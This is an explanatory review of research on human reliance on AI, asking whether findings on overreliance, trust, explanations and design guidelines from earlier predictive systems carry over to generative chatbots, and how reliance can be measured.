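# Do findings about human–AI interaction from earlier machine learning carry over to generative AI and chatbots?

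## What did research on earlier AI systems establish, and how was it tested?

Human–AI interaction is the study of how people use, judge and oversee computer systems that draw inferences under uncertainty. It is a branch of human–computer interaction and borrows from human factors, an older field that studies pilots, ships' crews and control-room operators. Much of its knowledge comes from systems that sort, score, forecast or recommend. Designers now apply the same findings to systems that write, converse and carry out tasks, but how far this is justified is an open question. A finding *transfers* when it holds for people working with both the older and newer kinds of system.

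Predictive AI, the older kind, returns a label, score, forecast or recommendation from a fixed set or scale. For example, a mail program might mark an incoming message as important or unimportant. Generative AI produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a request, as when someone asks a chatbot to write a reply to that message. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are generative models trained on text.

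Reliance means acting on a system's output. Someone who skips a message because a filter marked it unimportant has relied on the filter. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, as when the skipped message was urgent. Underreliance is rejecting correct output, as when a reader overrules the filter on a message it had sorted correctly. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and one's own judgement when it is wrong.

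Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match how much people rely on a system. A driver may have little faith in a navigation app but follow it anyway because there is no time to look at a map. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on systems to save time or lighten their workload. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

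### The standard experiment

To test how people use an AI's advice, researchers start with cases whose right answers they know, such as fifty beer reviews that are each clearly positive or negative. They also know which ones the AI gets wrong. A participant reads a review and judges it without help. The screen then shows the AI's recommendation, perhaps with a confidence score or an explanation, and the participant judges the review again and can change the first verdict. The researchers score the final verdicts against the known answers. They assign participants to different displays at random so that they can attribute a difference in scores between the groups to the display.

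Each final verdict falls into one of four cells, which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, set out as follows:

| | Person accepts the AI's answer | Person rejects the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

With more than two options to choose from, a person can also reject wrong advice and still pick a wrong answer.

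Researchers need a participant's first verdict to tell whether the AI changed their mind. If the participant and the AI both end on "positive", the participant may have already thought so before seeing the AI's answer. Not every study collects this first verdict. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, showed the recommendation together with the case and measured unaided accuracy in a separate group. They acknowledged that people who see an answer first tend to anchor on it and struggle to reason independently of it. Asking for a verdict first keeps that verdict independent of the AI, but it uses up any time the AI might have saved.

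Final scores also let researchers compare a person working with AI to either one alone. *Augmentation* means that the person does better with AI than without it. *Synergy*, which Bansal and colleagues call complementary performance, means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. An experiment by Lai and colleagues on spotting deceptive hotel reviews found augmentation without synergy. People alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%, so participants would have done better by accepting every AI recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tabulated eight earlier studies of AI explanations and found synergy in none of them.

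When the AI is much more accurate than the people using it, any display that makes them more compliant will raise their scores, and a researcher can mistake deference for understanding. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people were, so that blind agreement would gain nothing on average. Vasconcelos and colleagues did much the same. This makes the experiments somewhat artificial, because the researchers decide how often participants see wrong advice.

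### Principles from cockpits and calendars

The idea that people can rely on automation too much or too little came from work on industrial and aviation systems. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

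When faults are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one check in a thousand involves a real fault, and a detector always catches it but also goes off in 1% of the checks without a fault. A thousand checks then produce about eleven alarms, ten of them false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will usually be right, but will also ignore the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the fault was.

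People depend less on a diagnostic aid as its reliability falls, but *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites evidence that below roughly 75% reliability they may keep using it when they would do better to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley thought people's use of automation was hard to predict because trust, workload and risk interact and individuals differ widely.

Trust became the main proposed explanation for these patterns. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, begins with accidents in which people relied too heavily on automation. Pilots failed to take manual control as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated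 controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the automation, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a system and intends to use it may still lack the time to switch it on.

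On this account, people's trust in automation should match its capability, avoiding both overtrust and distrust. Lee and See call this match calibration, a word that later studies of AI mostly use for the agreement between stated or felt confidence and actual accuracy. Lee and See add that trust should change as capability changes. A person whose trust stays about the same while a system goes from excellent to poor has low *resolution*. Trust should also be *specific* to the function and the moment, so a user of the mail filter might reasonably trust it with newsletters and doubt it with first-time senders. To form such trust, people need to know what the automation has done, how it works and what its designers built it for.

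The advice is sensible and still widely cited, but it came from a review that drew much of its material from research on trust between people, such as couples, managers and employees, and trading partners. Lee and See described the findings on automation as confusing and seemingly conflicting, and said there was very little research on how personality, organisation or culture affects trust in machines. Some of the existing findings were counterintuitive. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the comparison group caught 18.7%.

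Interface designers disagreed about whether to build agents that would sense what a user was doing and step in, or better tools for users to operate directly. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed twelve principles for combining the two approaches, including asking the user when the goal is unclear, making an automated service easy to start or stop, and doing less, but correctly, when uncertain.

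Horvitz worked the principles out on LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and offered to put a meeting in the calendar. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help. Whether to act then depended on what a right or wrong guess was worth. Let *B* be the benefit of acting, compared with waiting, when the user does want the service, and *C* the cost of acting, compared with waiting, when the user does not. Acting is the better choice when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which puts the threshold at

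*p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a wanted action would help as much as an unwanted one would harm, the program should act once the probability that the user wants it passes one half. If the user is deep in another task and an interruption would do twice as much harm, the threshold rises to two thirds. Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but asking before a wanted action is somewhat less useful than simply doing it. There are therefore two thresholds, and the program waits below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

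By the same reasoning, when LookOut could not identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. It also waited longer to offer help with longer messages, because timing data from several users showed that people wanted more time with these before accepting help. Horvitz supported the principles with this prototype and with decision theory. He did not compare people scheduling meetings with and without LookOut, so his case is more a good argument about design than a finding about users.

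### Microsoft's eighteen guidelines

By the late 2010s, advice on designing human–AI interaction was scattered across academic papers, company manuals and magazine articles. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, set out to consolidate it. They gathered 168 candidate guidelines from such sources. Three team members grouped the candidates into 35 concepts, and the team then dropped those it judged too vague, too tied to one kind of product or not specific to AI, leaving 20. Eleven team members each spent an hour looking for examples of the guidelines in products they chose, covering 13 products in total. The team then merged, split and removed guidelines to reach a set of 18.

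The final list of 18 guidelines runs from first use to long-term use. According to these guidelines, designers should make clear what a system can do and how well, make unwanted help easy to dismiss and mistakes easy to correct, explain why the system did what it did, and change its behaviour cautiously over time. Eight of the guidelines correspond to principles in Horvitz's paper. The principle behind LookOut's thresholds, weighing the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, is missing because it concerns the underlying model and an inspector cannot see it on the screen. "Build trust" was dropped as too vague, and "Establish that the bot is not human" was dropped as too specific to one scenario, a judgement that looks less sound now that chatbots are common.

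For the main test, the team used mailing lists at a large software company to recruit 49 practitioners with experience in interaction design or research. Each examined one feature of a familiar product for cases where the design followed or broke each guideline. The 20 products came from ten categories, including shopping recommendations, route planning, step counting, feed filtering, autocomplete and web search. Nearly all of the AI examined was predictive.

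After the team removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 responses remained: 313 in which the product applied a guideline, 277 in which it violated one, 89 neutral ones, and 106 in which the practitioner judged that the guideline did not apply. Practitioners found examples of every guideline in most product categories, which is fair evidence that the guidelines were relevant to the consumer products of 2018. They also rated each guideline for clarity, and the team reworded nine that people had confused with others. Eleven more experts preferred the new wording for all but one of the nine.

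The practitioners sometimes disagreed even about whether a guideline was relevant to a product. One thought that social bias could not arise in a navigation app, while another, testing the same category of product, noticed that the app assumed every pedestrian walked at a healthy person's pace. Practitioners found the guidelines on social norms and social bias the least clear of the 18.

The exercise could not show that following the guidelines helps users. Nobody measured whether people made fewer mistakes, relied on products more appropriately or liked them more when the products followed more of the guidelines. A music service that gave no reason for a recommendation was counted as violating a guideline, whether or not listeners wanted a reason. Amershi and colleagues cite work by Bunt and colleagues (2012) suggesting that explanations may matter less when a bad recommendation does little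 harm. The guidelines are best read as organised professional advice that was checked for clarity and coverage. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* now illustrates them with generative products such as Copilot in Word and Google Gemini, which shows that designers can apply them to generative AI, but not that doing so helps users.

### The dispute over explanations

Explanations had attracted a large volume of research, and the guideline on explaining the system's behaviour was among those that products violated most often. But experiments on explanations were already producing mixed results, so it was unclear whether products needed more of them.

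Bansal and colleagues ran their study with 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American exam in logical reasoning. The advice came from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers had trained to choose among fixed answers, which made it predictive AI in this study. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Every group with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. For the LSAT questions, they were short written arguments that one of the researchers had prepared from a study guide. Participants earned more for correct answers, and in the review tasks the larger bonuses began at 90% accuracy, so participants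 could not earn them by simply copying the AI.

People working with the AI did better than either did alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence score reached 89%. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy therefore tended to rise on the cases the AI had got right and fall on those it had got wrong, and the average hid these opposite effects. Participants in the review tasks rated explanations with highlights chosen by a human expert as more useful than those with automatic highlights, but they did not make significantly better decisions with them.

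Book reviews were an exception in the same study. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were easy for people to spot, and that participants grew warier after seeing a few obvious mistakes. That is a guess made after the fact, but it hints that the effect of an explanation depends on how easily people can catch the AI's mistake.

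Earlier attempts to reduce overreliance on AI had succeeded mainly with cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make people think before they accept AI output. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the output against the benefit of being right. They argued that in several earlier studies, checking the AI's explanation took about as much work as doing the task unaided, so people had little reason to check. They tested this idea in five experiments with a total of 731 participants.

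Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, right 80% of the time, suggested an exit, and in some conditions the screen also highlighted the path to it. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not detectably change overreliance. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance, because following a coloured line is far less work than solving the maze. Writing the same path out as "left, up, right, up" did not reduce overreliance compared with the suggestion alone. When the display turned the line blue where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Participants also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

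These results fit with those of Bansal and colleagues better than the two titles suggest. An explanation seems to help when it makes an error easy to find, and otherwise it may only make the advice more persuasive. However, the evidence that explanations help comes from an unusually favourable task. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced the line would find the mistake. Participants had to work through the logic of the question to find the flaw in a written argument for a wrong LSAT answer. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 17% in the review tasks and 2% in the LSAT task reported using them to check the AI's answer.

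## Why might those findings fail to carry over to generative systems?

Much of the research on AI-assisted decisions still concerns predictive AI. *Thinking Twice* (2026) describes recent work in information systems as centred on classification and prediction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues consider it unclear how far results on conventional algorithms extend to newer systems. The question is hard to answer partly because "findings" covers several things. A *design principle* is advice about what to build, such as telling users how well a system works. A *measured effect* is the result of an experiment, such as how much less people use a tool after seeing it fail. A *measuring instrument* is the means of getting that result, such as the table that sorts accepted and rejected answers.

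A design principle can carry over to generative systems even when the method for applying it does not. One such principle is to tell users how well a system works. For a mail filter, a designer can measure accuracy on a thousand messages that people have already sorted and show the result on the settings page. The principle is just as sensible for a chatbot that drafts replies, but there is no agreed set of correct replies to test it on, and one user would delete a draft that another would send unchanged. Whether showing an accuracy figure would change how people rely on the drafts is a separate question that only an experiment could settle.

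Measured effects can also diverge. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The researchers planted errors in one, three or five of the ten, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool drew it correctly. A bid succeeded if it was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, and the bidder paid that price rather than their bid. Participants therefore had reason to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

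Experiments with older algorithms had found that people turn away from them after seeing mistakes, and Anthis and colleagues found the same effect. Average bids for the AI tool fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Papenmeier and colleagues had also found, in 2022, that people judged a predictive model less accurate when it failed on tasks labelled easy. Anthis and colleagues therefore expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Easy errors did, however, do more to lower participants' questionnaire ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. Papenmeier's participants had also given an opinion, so the older effect may have carried over to what people believe about a tool but not to what they will pay for it.

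### What changes when the system writes its answer

Each diagram in the diagram experiment was either right or wrong, which is unusual for generative AI. Most requests to a chatbot differ from the standard experiment in several ways, and each difference removes a condition that the older studies relied on.

A chatbot may write a different reply each time it gets the same prompt, and several of the replies may be good. This breaks the assumption that the AI has one answer to each case, which holds for a mail filter that always gives the same message the same label. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, call this *generative variability*. They acknowledge that it violates a common rule of interface design, that a system should respond consistently to the same input, but regard it as a strength because it lets users explore.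 Tests of code generators already use this variability in a measure called pass@*k*, which gives a model *k* attempts and counts a success if any one of them works. A model that succeeds on 30% of single attempts would succeed 83% of the time with five independent ones, though the user still has to pick out the attempt that works. Researchers can remove the variability by showing every participant the same saved answer, but participants then lack the "try again" button that real users have.

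Answers can also be partly right, but the older table of reliance only covers accepting or rejecting a whole answer. Suppose a chatbot summarises a report in ten sentences and one of them is false. Someone who deletes that sentence and keeps the rest has relied on the summary appropriately. Someone who forwards all ten has overrelied on one sentence if the researcher scores sentences, or on the whole summary if the researcher scores summaries. Overreliance rates are therefore not comparable between studies that score sentences and studies that score summaries.

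Some generative tasks, such as writing a wedding toast or naming a shop, have no correct answer to score against. For this reason, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, object to guidance from Google that tells designers to weigh false positives against false negatives, which they consider meaningless measures for generative uses. Their objection is too broad, since code can fail its tests and a chatbot can give the wrong dose of a drug. But where a task has no wrong output, overreliance cannot be defined as accepting wrong output, even though the result may still disappoint the user. Weisz and colleagues point out that better models might remove plain flaws such as bugs and invented facts, but that mismatches between what users want, what they type and what they get would remain.

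LookOut, Horvitz's calendar assistant, had a single task, so a designer could estimate how often it performed well. One person may use a chatbot to plan a holiday, check a contract and debug a program within an hour. The chatbot's average accuracy depends on the mix of tasks, which differs from user to user. The older studies assumed that the task was fixed in advance. When it isn't, practitioners can wrongly take strong results on benchmark tasks as a sign of similar gains on a much wider set of untested ones, as *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes.

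Users also write their own requests, and *Who Does What?* (2026) identifies this human input as a factor that research on algorithmic decisions has studied less. In the beer-review experiment, everyone received the same recommendation for the same review. When people write their own questions, the quality of the advice depends partly on who is asking, so researchers can no longer hold the AI's accuracy constant. People who know a subject well may both ask better questions and judge the answers better, and comparing final scores would not separate the two advantages. Writing a good prompt is also difficult, and after a poor answer users may not know whether their prompt or the tool caused it.

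In earlier studies of explanations, researchers could remove the explanation without changing the recommendation. A chatbot usually writes its reasons and its answer together, and asking for reasons can change the answer. If one group asks for reasons and another doesn't, the two groups may therefore also receive different advice. Because the reasons are generated too, they can contain errors of their own.

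Users can see that a label with a score of 55% is doubtful, but a chatbot's false sentences can read as smoothly as its true ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on basic tasks and recorded 5,823 failed attempts, of which 95% were wrong answers and 3% were refusals. Most of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images, so the proportions may differ for text. When they failed, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Older experiments could hold the form of the advice constant and vary only its content, but a chatbot's wording and friendly or humanlike manner can affect how much people rely on it even when its accuracy stays the same.

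Finally, the standard experiment treats its cases as separate trials, so a bad recommendation on one beer review doesn't affect the next. In a conversation, a mistake in one reply can make later replies worse, and so can the user's response to it. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) cites tests by Laban and colleagues in which LLMs did worse over several turns than in a single turn, often because they relied on an early assumption and did not recover from it. If the conversation is the right unit to score, fifty exchanges with a chatbot may yield one data point rather than the fifty that the standard experiment would give.

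These differences apply to some uses more than others. The older findings are most likely to hold when a student asks a chatbot a single multiple-choice question and gets back a letter, because this is nearly the same as using a predictive aid. All of the differences apply when someone spends an afternoon drafting a business plan with a chatbot.

### Learning where a system fails

To rely on a system appropriately without checking everything, a user has to guess which answers are wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn to do this with predictive AI. They define a system's *error boundary* as the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. The user's *mental model*, in this narrow sense, is a belief about where that line is. Where the belief is wrong, the user relies on the system too much or too little.

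In the study's game, crowd workers inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. Workers could not learn to spot defects themselves, because the researchers had generated the rule for a defect at random. They could only accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that gave the correct one. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. By the same arithmetic as Horvitz's threshold, accepting made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right (16 divided by 4 + 16).

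Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern. For one worker, it failed on small circles of any colour. She first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only after further losses put the two lessons together. Most of her wrong decisions came in roughly the first 45 rounds. Workers in general moved closer to the best possible play over time, but how far they got depended on the shape of the error boundary:

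- **Complexity.** Scores were lower when Marvin failed on two combinations of features (say, red squares and small circles) than when it failed on one.
- **Number of features.** Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, since the errors could then follow more possible patterns.
- **Randomness.** When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never on others, workers still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, the share making the best choice stayed near one half.

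Two equally accurate systems can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to the people working with them. If anything, the results overstate how well people can learn, because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove those who were not trying.

An LLM seems likely to be a harder case on all three counts. A written request has no short list of visible features, the model's failures need not follow a simple rule, and the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. This is an inference from the game, which did not include an LLM. Where a system fails can also change. Related work from 2019 by the same researchers showed that an update that makes a system more accurate overall can still hurt the team's results if it introduces errors where users had learned to trust the system. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports such changes in LLMs that had to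 apply rules with chained exceptions. Several results did not recur six weeks later with the same prompts and test software. The particular failures also changed between months without any announced change of version, so a user who had learned the old ones would have had no warning.

### Guessing from one task to the next

People can't test a chatbot on every task, so they judge from a few answers how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the *human generalization function*, meaning a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, given how it answered another. They show why it matters with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second is more capable, but a user who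 sees it solve an advanced problem may give it all three kinds of work. If the work is evenly split, a third of the answers will be wrong, whereas a user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

To measure such guesses, the researchers asked survey participants how likely an LLM was to answer a given question correctly. Participants then saw how an LLM had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, so in later rounds the researchers favoured pairs that were likely to change people's minds. They also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the revisions. It predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate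 after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

They then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight LLMs, the strongest of which was GPT-4. For each question, let *y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *b* be the predicted belief, from 0 to 1, that it will. The score is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

averaged over pairs of questions and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight *α* sets how much a wrong answer matters, and corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). With *α* = 1 the user needs 50% confidence, and GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. With *α* = 99 the user needs 99% confidence, and GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379, while the small model Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes are costly.

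Their figures do show the reversal, but it is very small. At *α* = 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to the average doubt about those questions. People would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance on the questions it went on to fail, and Alpaca about 61%. These percentages are BERT's predictions, based on a survey about unnamed LLMs, not the views of people who had used either model. The ranking of these 2024 models is now out of date, but a more lasting finding is that people expected success on most of the questions that *every* one of these models failed.

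*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI that is strong in one area to be strong in others, and keep expecting this even after seeing evidence against it. This is a reasonable expectation to have of a person, since someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one. But *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that LLMs frequently pass one test of a concept and fail another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy.

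More recent experiments have found other kinds of misjudgement. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI help to save 68.5 seconds on a task. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones. Experience does not always correct such errors. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people predicted how strongly a chatbot would show certain behavioural traits, and their predictions were worse after ten minutes of conversation with it. Neither study measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, so both experiments support the worry about mental models only indirectly.

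Anthis and colleagues propose that reliance depends on how clearly users perceive a tool's limits, whether or not those limits resemble human ones. Their example is a calculator, which people rely on without hesitation even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation. In their experiment, easy and hard errors both followed an easily noticed pattern, which might be why the difference between them mattered so little. They suggest testing the idea with errors that are harder to predict.

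### IBM's six principles

In a 2024 paper, Weisz and colleagues, all at IBM, proposed new guidelines for generative AI. They argued that the existing guidelines leave out issues such as variable outputs and the risk of copying protected work, and that some of the existing advice matters less than before. For example, Microsoft's guideline on explaining what a system did is less important for a person who only wants a good picture and may not care why the system drew it that way. Microsoft's guideline on making clear what a system can do is still desirable but hard to follow, because generative models have abilities that their own developers did not anticipate.

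Three of IBM's six principles reinterpret known issues. *Design responsibly* covers user needs and possible harms, and now includes deciding whether to expose or restrict a system's unplanned abilities. *Design for mental models* means teaching users that the same request can produce different results. *Design for appropriate trust and reliance* includes showing the sources behind an output and adding friction at key decisions so that people stop to think.

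Weisz and colleagues present the other three as specific to generative AI. *Design for generative variability* means helping people compare, sort and keep multiple outputs. *Design for co-creation* means letting them shape the process through help with prompts, adjustable settings and shared editing of the result. *Design for imperfection* means marking uncertain passages and offering ways to repair or regenerate an output. This last principle is not entirely new, since Microsoft's list already included making clear how well a system works and making its mistakes easy to correct. The main change is that users can now rewrite a draft instead of overruling a label.

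The team developed the principles in four rounds. A review of research and commercial products produced seven principles. The team revised these after comments from workshop participants and IBM designers. In the third round, 18 practitioners at IBM examined nine products, two per product, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Midjourney, GitHub Copilot and the music generator AIVA. They found 286 examples of the principles in use, with at least one for every strategy the team had listed. Four practitioners, all looking at image or music generators, judged the principle on trust and reliance irrelevant to their product. The team kept it and added examples of problems in creative output, such as bias and underrepresentation.

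In the last round, two IBM product teams used the principles in 90-minute workshops and came up with 46 and 56 design ideas. Fourteen of the earlier evaluators then rated the clarity of the final wording at 4.58 out of 5, up from 4.29. This is good evidence that designers can understand the principles and get ideas from them. As with Microsoft's guidelines, nobody tested whether people using the resulting products make better decisions. Here, the authors and the practitioners also worked for the same company.

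### The case that interaction principles last

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* that guidelines from earlier research still apply to LLM agents. They acknowledge that many studies of human–agent interaction predate LLMs and used agents that were scripted or confined to one domain. But they think the resulting guidelines hold because these "reflect the structure of the human–agent relationship" and not the technology inside the agent. A person who hands over work needs to know what to expect, to be able to take back control, and to recover when something goes wrong, whether a script or an LLM is doing the work. They add that greater capability makes these principles more urgent, because an agent that can act over many steps and remember earlier sessions has even more need to set expectations and repair its failures than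 a scripted assistant did.

Their evidence comes from a search of the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, for papers published since 2019. It returned 216 records, of which 106 remained after the team removed those without human users, without evidence for their claims or otherwise out of scope. The papers cover negotiation, education, health, teamwork, games and customer service, among other areas. From them the team drew 14 principles for four stages of working with an agent:

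| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| At the start | Set accurate expectations; fit humanlike features to the task; make clear what kind of relationship this is, such as assistant or companion |
| During interaction | Negotiate shared control; make intentions visible; use appropriate social cues; limit unrequested interruptions |
| Over time | Adapt to the user's changing state; remember goals and values as well as past actions; prevent unhealthy dependency; behave consistently |
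| When things go wrong | Share the work of repair; fit the recovery to the type of failure; combine an explanation with an acknowledgement of the mistake |

Three evaluators then rated nine products on every applicable principle, from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed), which took about an hour and a half per product. ChatGPT averaged +1.14, Claude's chat product +0.64 and the programming agent Claude Code +0.43. Ash, a mental-health agent, averaged −0.20, and the companion service Character.ai averaged −0.36, the lowest of those Zhu and colleagues discuss. Across all nine products, the principle on preventing unhealthy dependency scored lowest, at −1.22. The ratings show that people can use the principles to find plausible faults in current agents. But they measure how well a product follows the principles, and users of a high-scoring product could still accept wrong answers.

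Findings that rest on people's limited attention and the effort of checking have a good chance of lasting, because both persist whatever system people use. Similar advice also recurs across lists of design guidelines, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the lists are not independent. Microsoft's guidelines, IBM's principles and the 14 from Zhu and colleagues all include advice to set accurate expectations. However, the IBM team consulted Microsoft's guidelines and borrowed the method used to develop them, and Zhu and colleagues refined their themes against both Microsoft's list and Horvitz's principles.

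A principle may also last because it is too general to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues advise designers to fit humanlike features to the task and to test whether these help or hinder their particular users. No experiment could contradict this advice, and it does not help a designer decide whether to give a chatbot a name and a face. Their principle on intentions has the same weakness, because it recommends showing the agent's reasoning, but not too much or too little of it.

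A study can become less relevant when newer systems rarely have the problem it examined, even if the principle drawn from it still holds. The advice that users and systems should share the work of repair comes mainly from a 2022 experiment by Foosherian and colleagues on conversational agents that failed to understand a user's phrasing. Participants preferred that both sides adapt, liked it less when only the agent adapted, and least when only they did. LLMs can handle most rephrasings, so this problem has largely gone. A chatbot that has misunderstood a user's purpose needs a different kind of repair, and a preference about phrasing is weak evidence for how to provide it.

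Principles specific enough to guide a choice are less certain to carry over. Zhu and colleagues recommend putting consistent behaviour even above accuracy, because people can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones. The Marvin experiments support this for predictive AI. IBM's principles, however, include making use of varied outputs, which cause some of the unpredictability. A designer might try to satisfy both by letting the wording of drafts vary while keeping the system good at the same tasks, but neither paper tests such a design.

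Zhu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that principles are vague. They reply that researchers can use principles to decide what to measure. An evaluation of shared control, for example, would check whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect an agent. That is useful, but researchers still need to run the experiments. An agent with a stop button and an agent that asks for approval before every step both give the user control. Researchers can't predict from the principle alone which of them would lead people to catch more mistakes, or how many approvals people would click through without reading.

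## Can reliance on a chatbot be measured in the same way?

To find out whether an older result transfers, researchers need a measure of reliance that means the same thing for both kinds of system. The easiest method is to ask people how much they rely on the AI, but their answers match their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance followed the AI's advice more often, but their scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Researchers who study appropriate reliance therefore measure it by counting people's decisions.

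### Counting changed minds

Different counts can give very different pictures of the same behaviour. Suppose a participant judges 20 beer reviews as positive or negative, sees an AI's verdict on each, and then gives a final verdict:

| First verdict and AI's verdict | Reviews | Final verdict matches the AI | Final verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI right | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Person wrong, AI wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 |
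| Person wrong, AI right | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 14 |

The *agreement rate* is the share of final verdicts that match the AI's:

agreement rate = matching final verdicts / all final verdicts = 16/20 = 80%.

That looks like heavy reliance, but the participant had already reached the AI's verdict on 12 of the reviews before seeing it. The *switch rate*, or switch fraction in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), leaves those cases out:

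switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / first disagreements = 4/8 = 50%.

Neither figure shows whether the participant switched at the right times. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore divided the disagreements according to who was right, which gives a pair of measures:

adoption rate = right advice adopted / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right = 3/6 = 50%

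resistance rate = right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong = 1/2 = 50%.

Schemmer and colleagues call the adoption rate relative AI reliance and the resistance rate relative self-reliance. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both. Someone who accepts all the advice has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and someone who ignores it all has the reverse.

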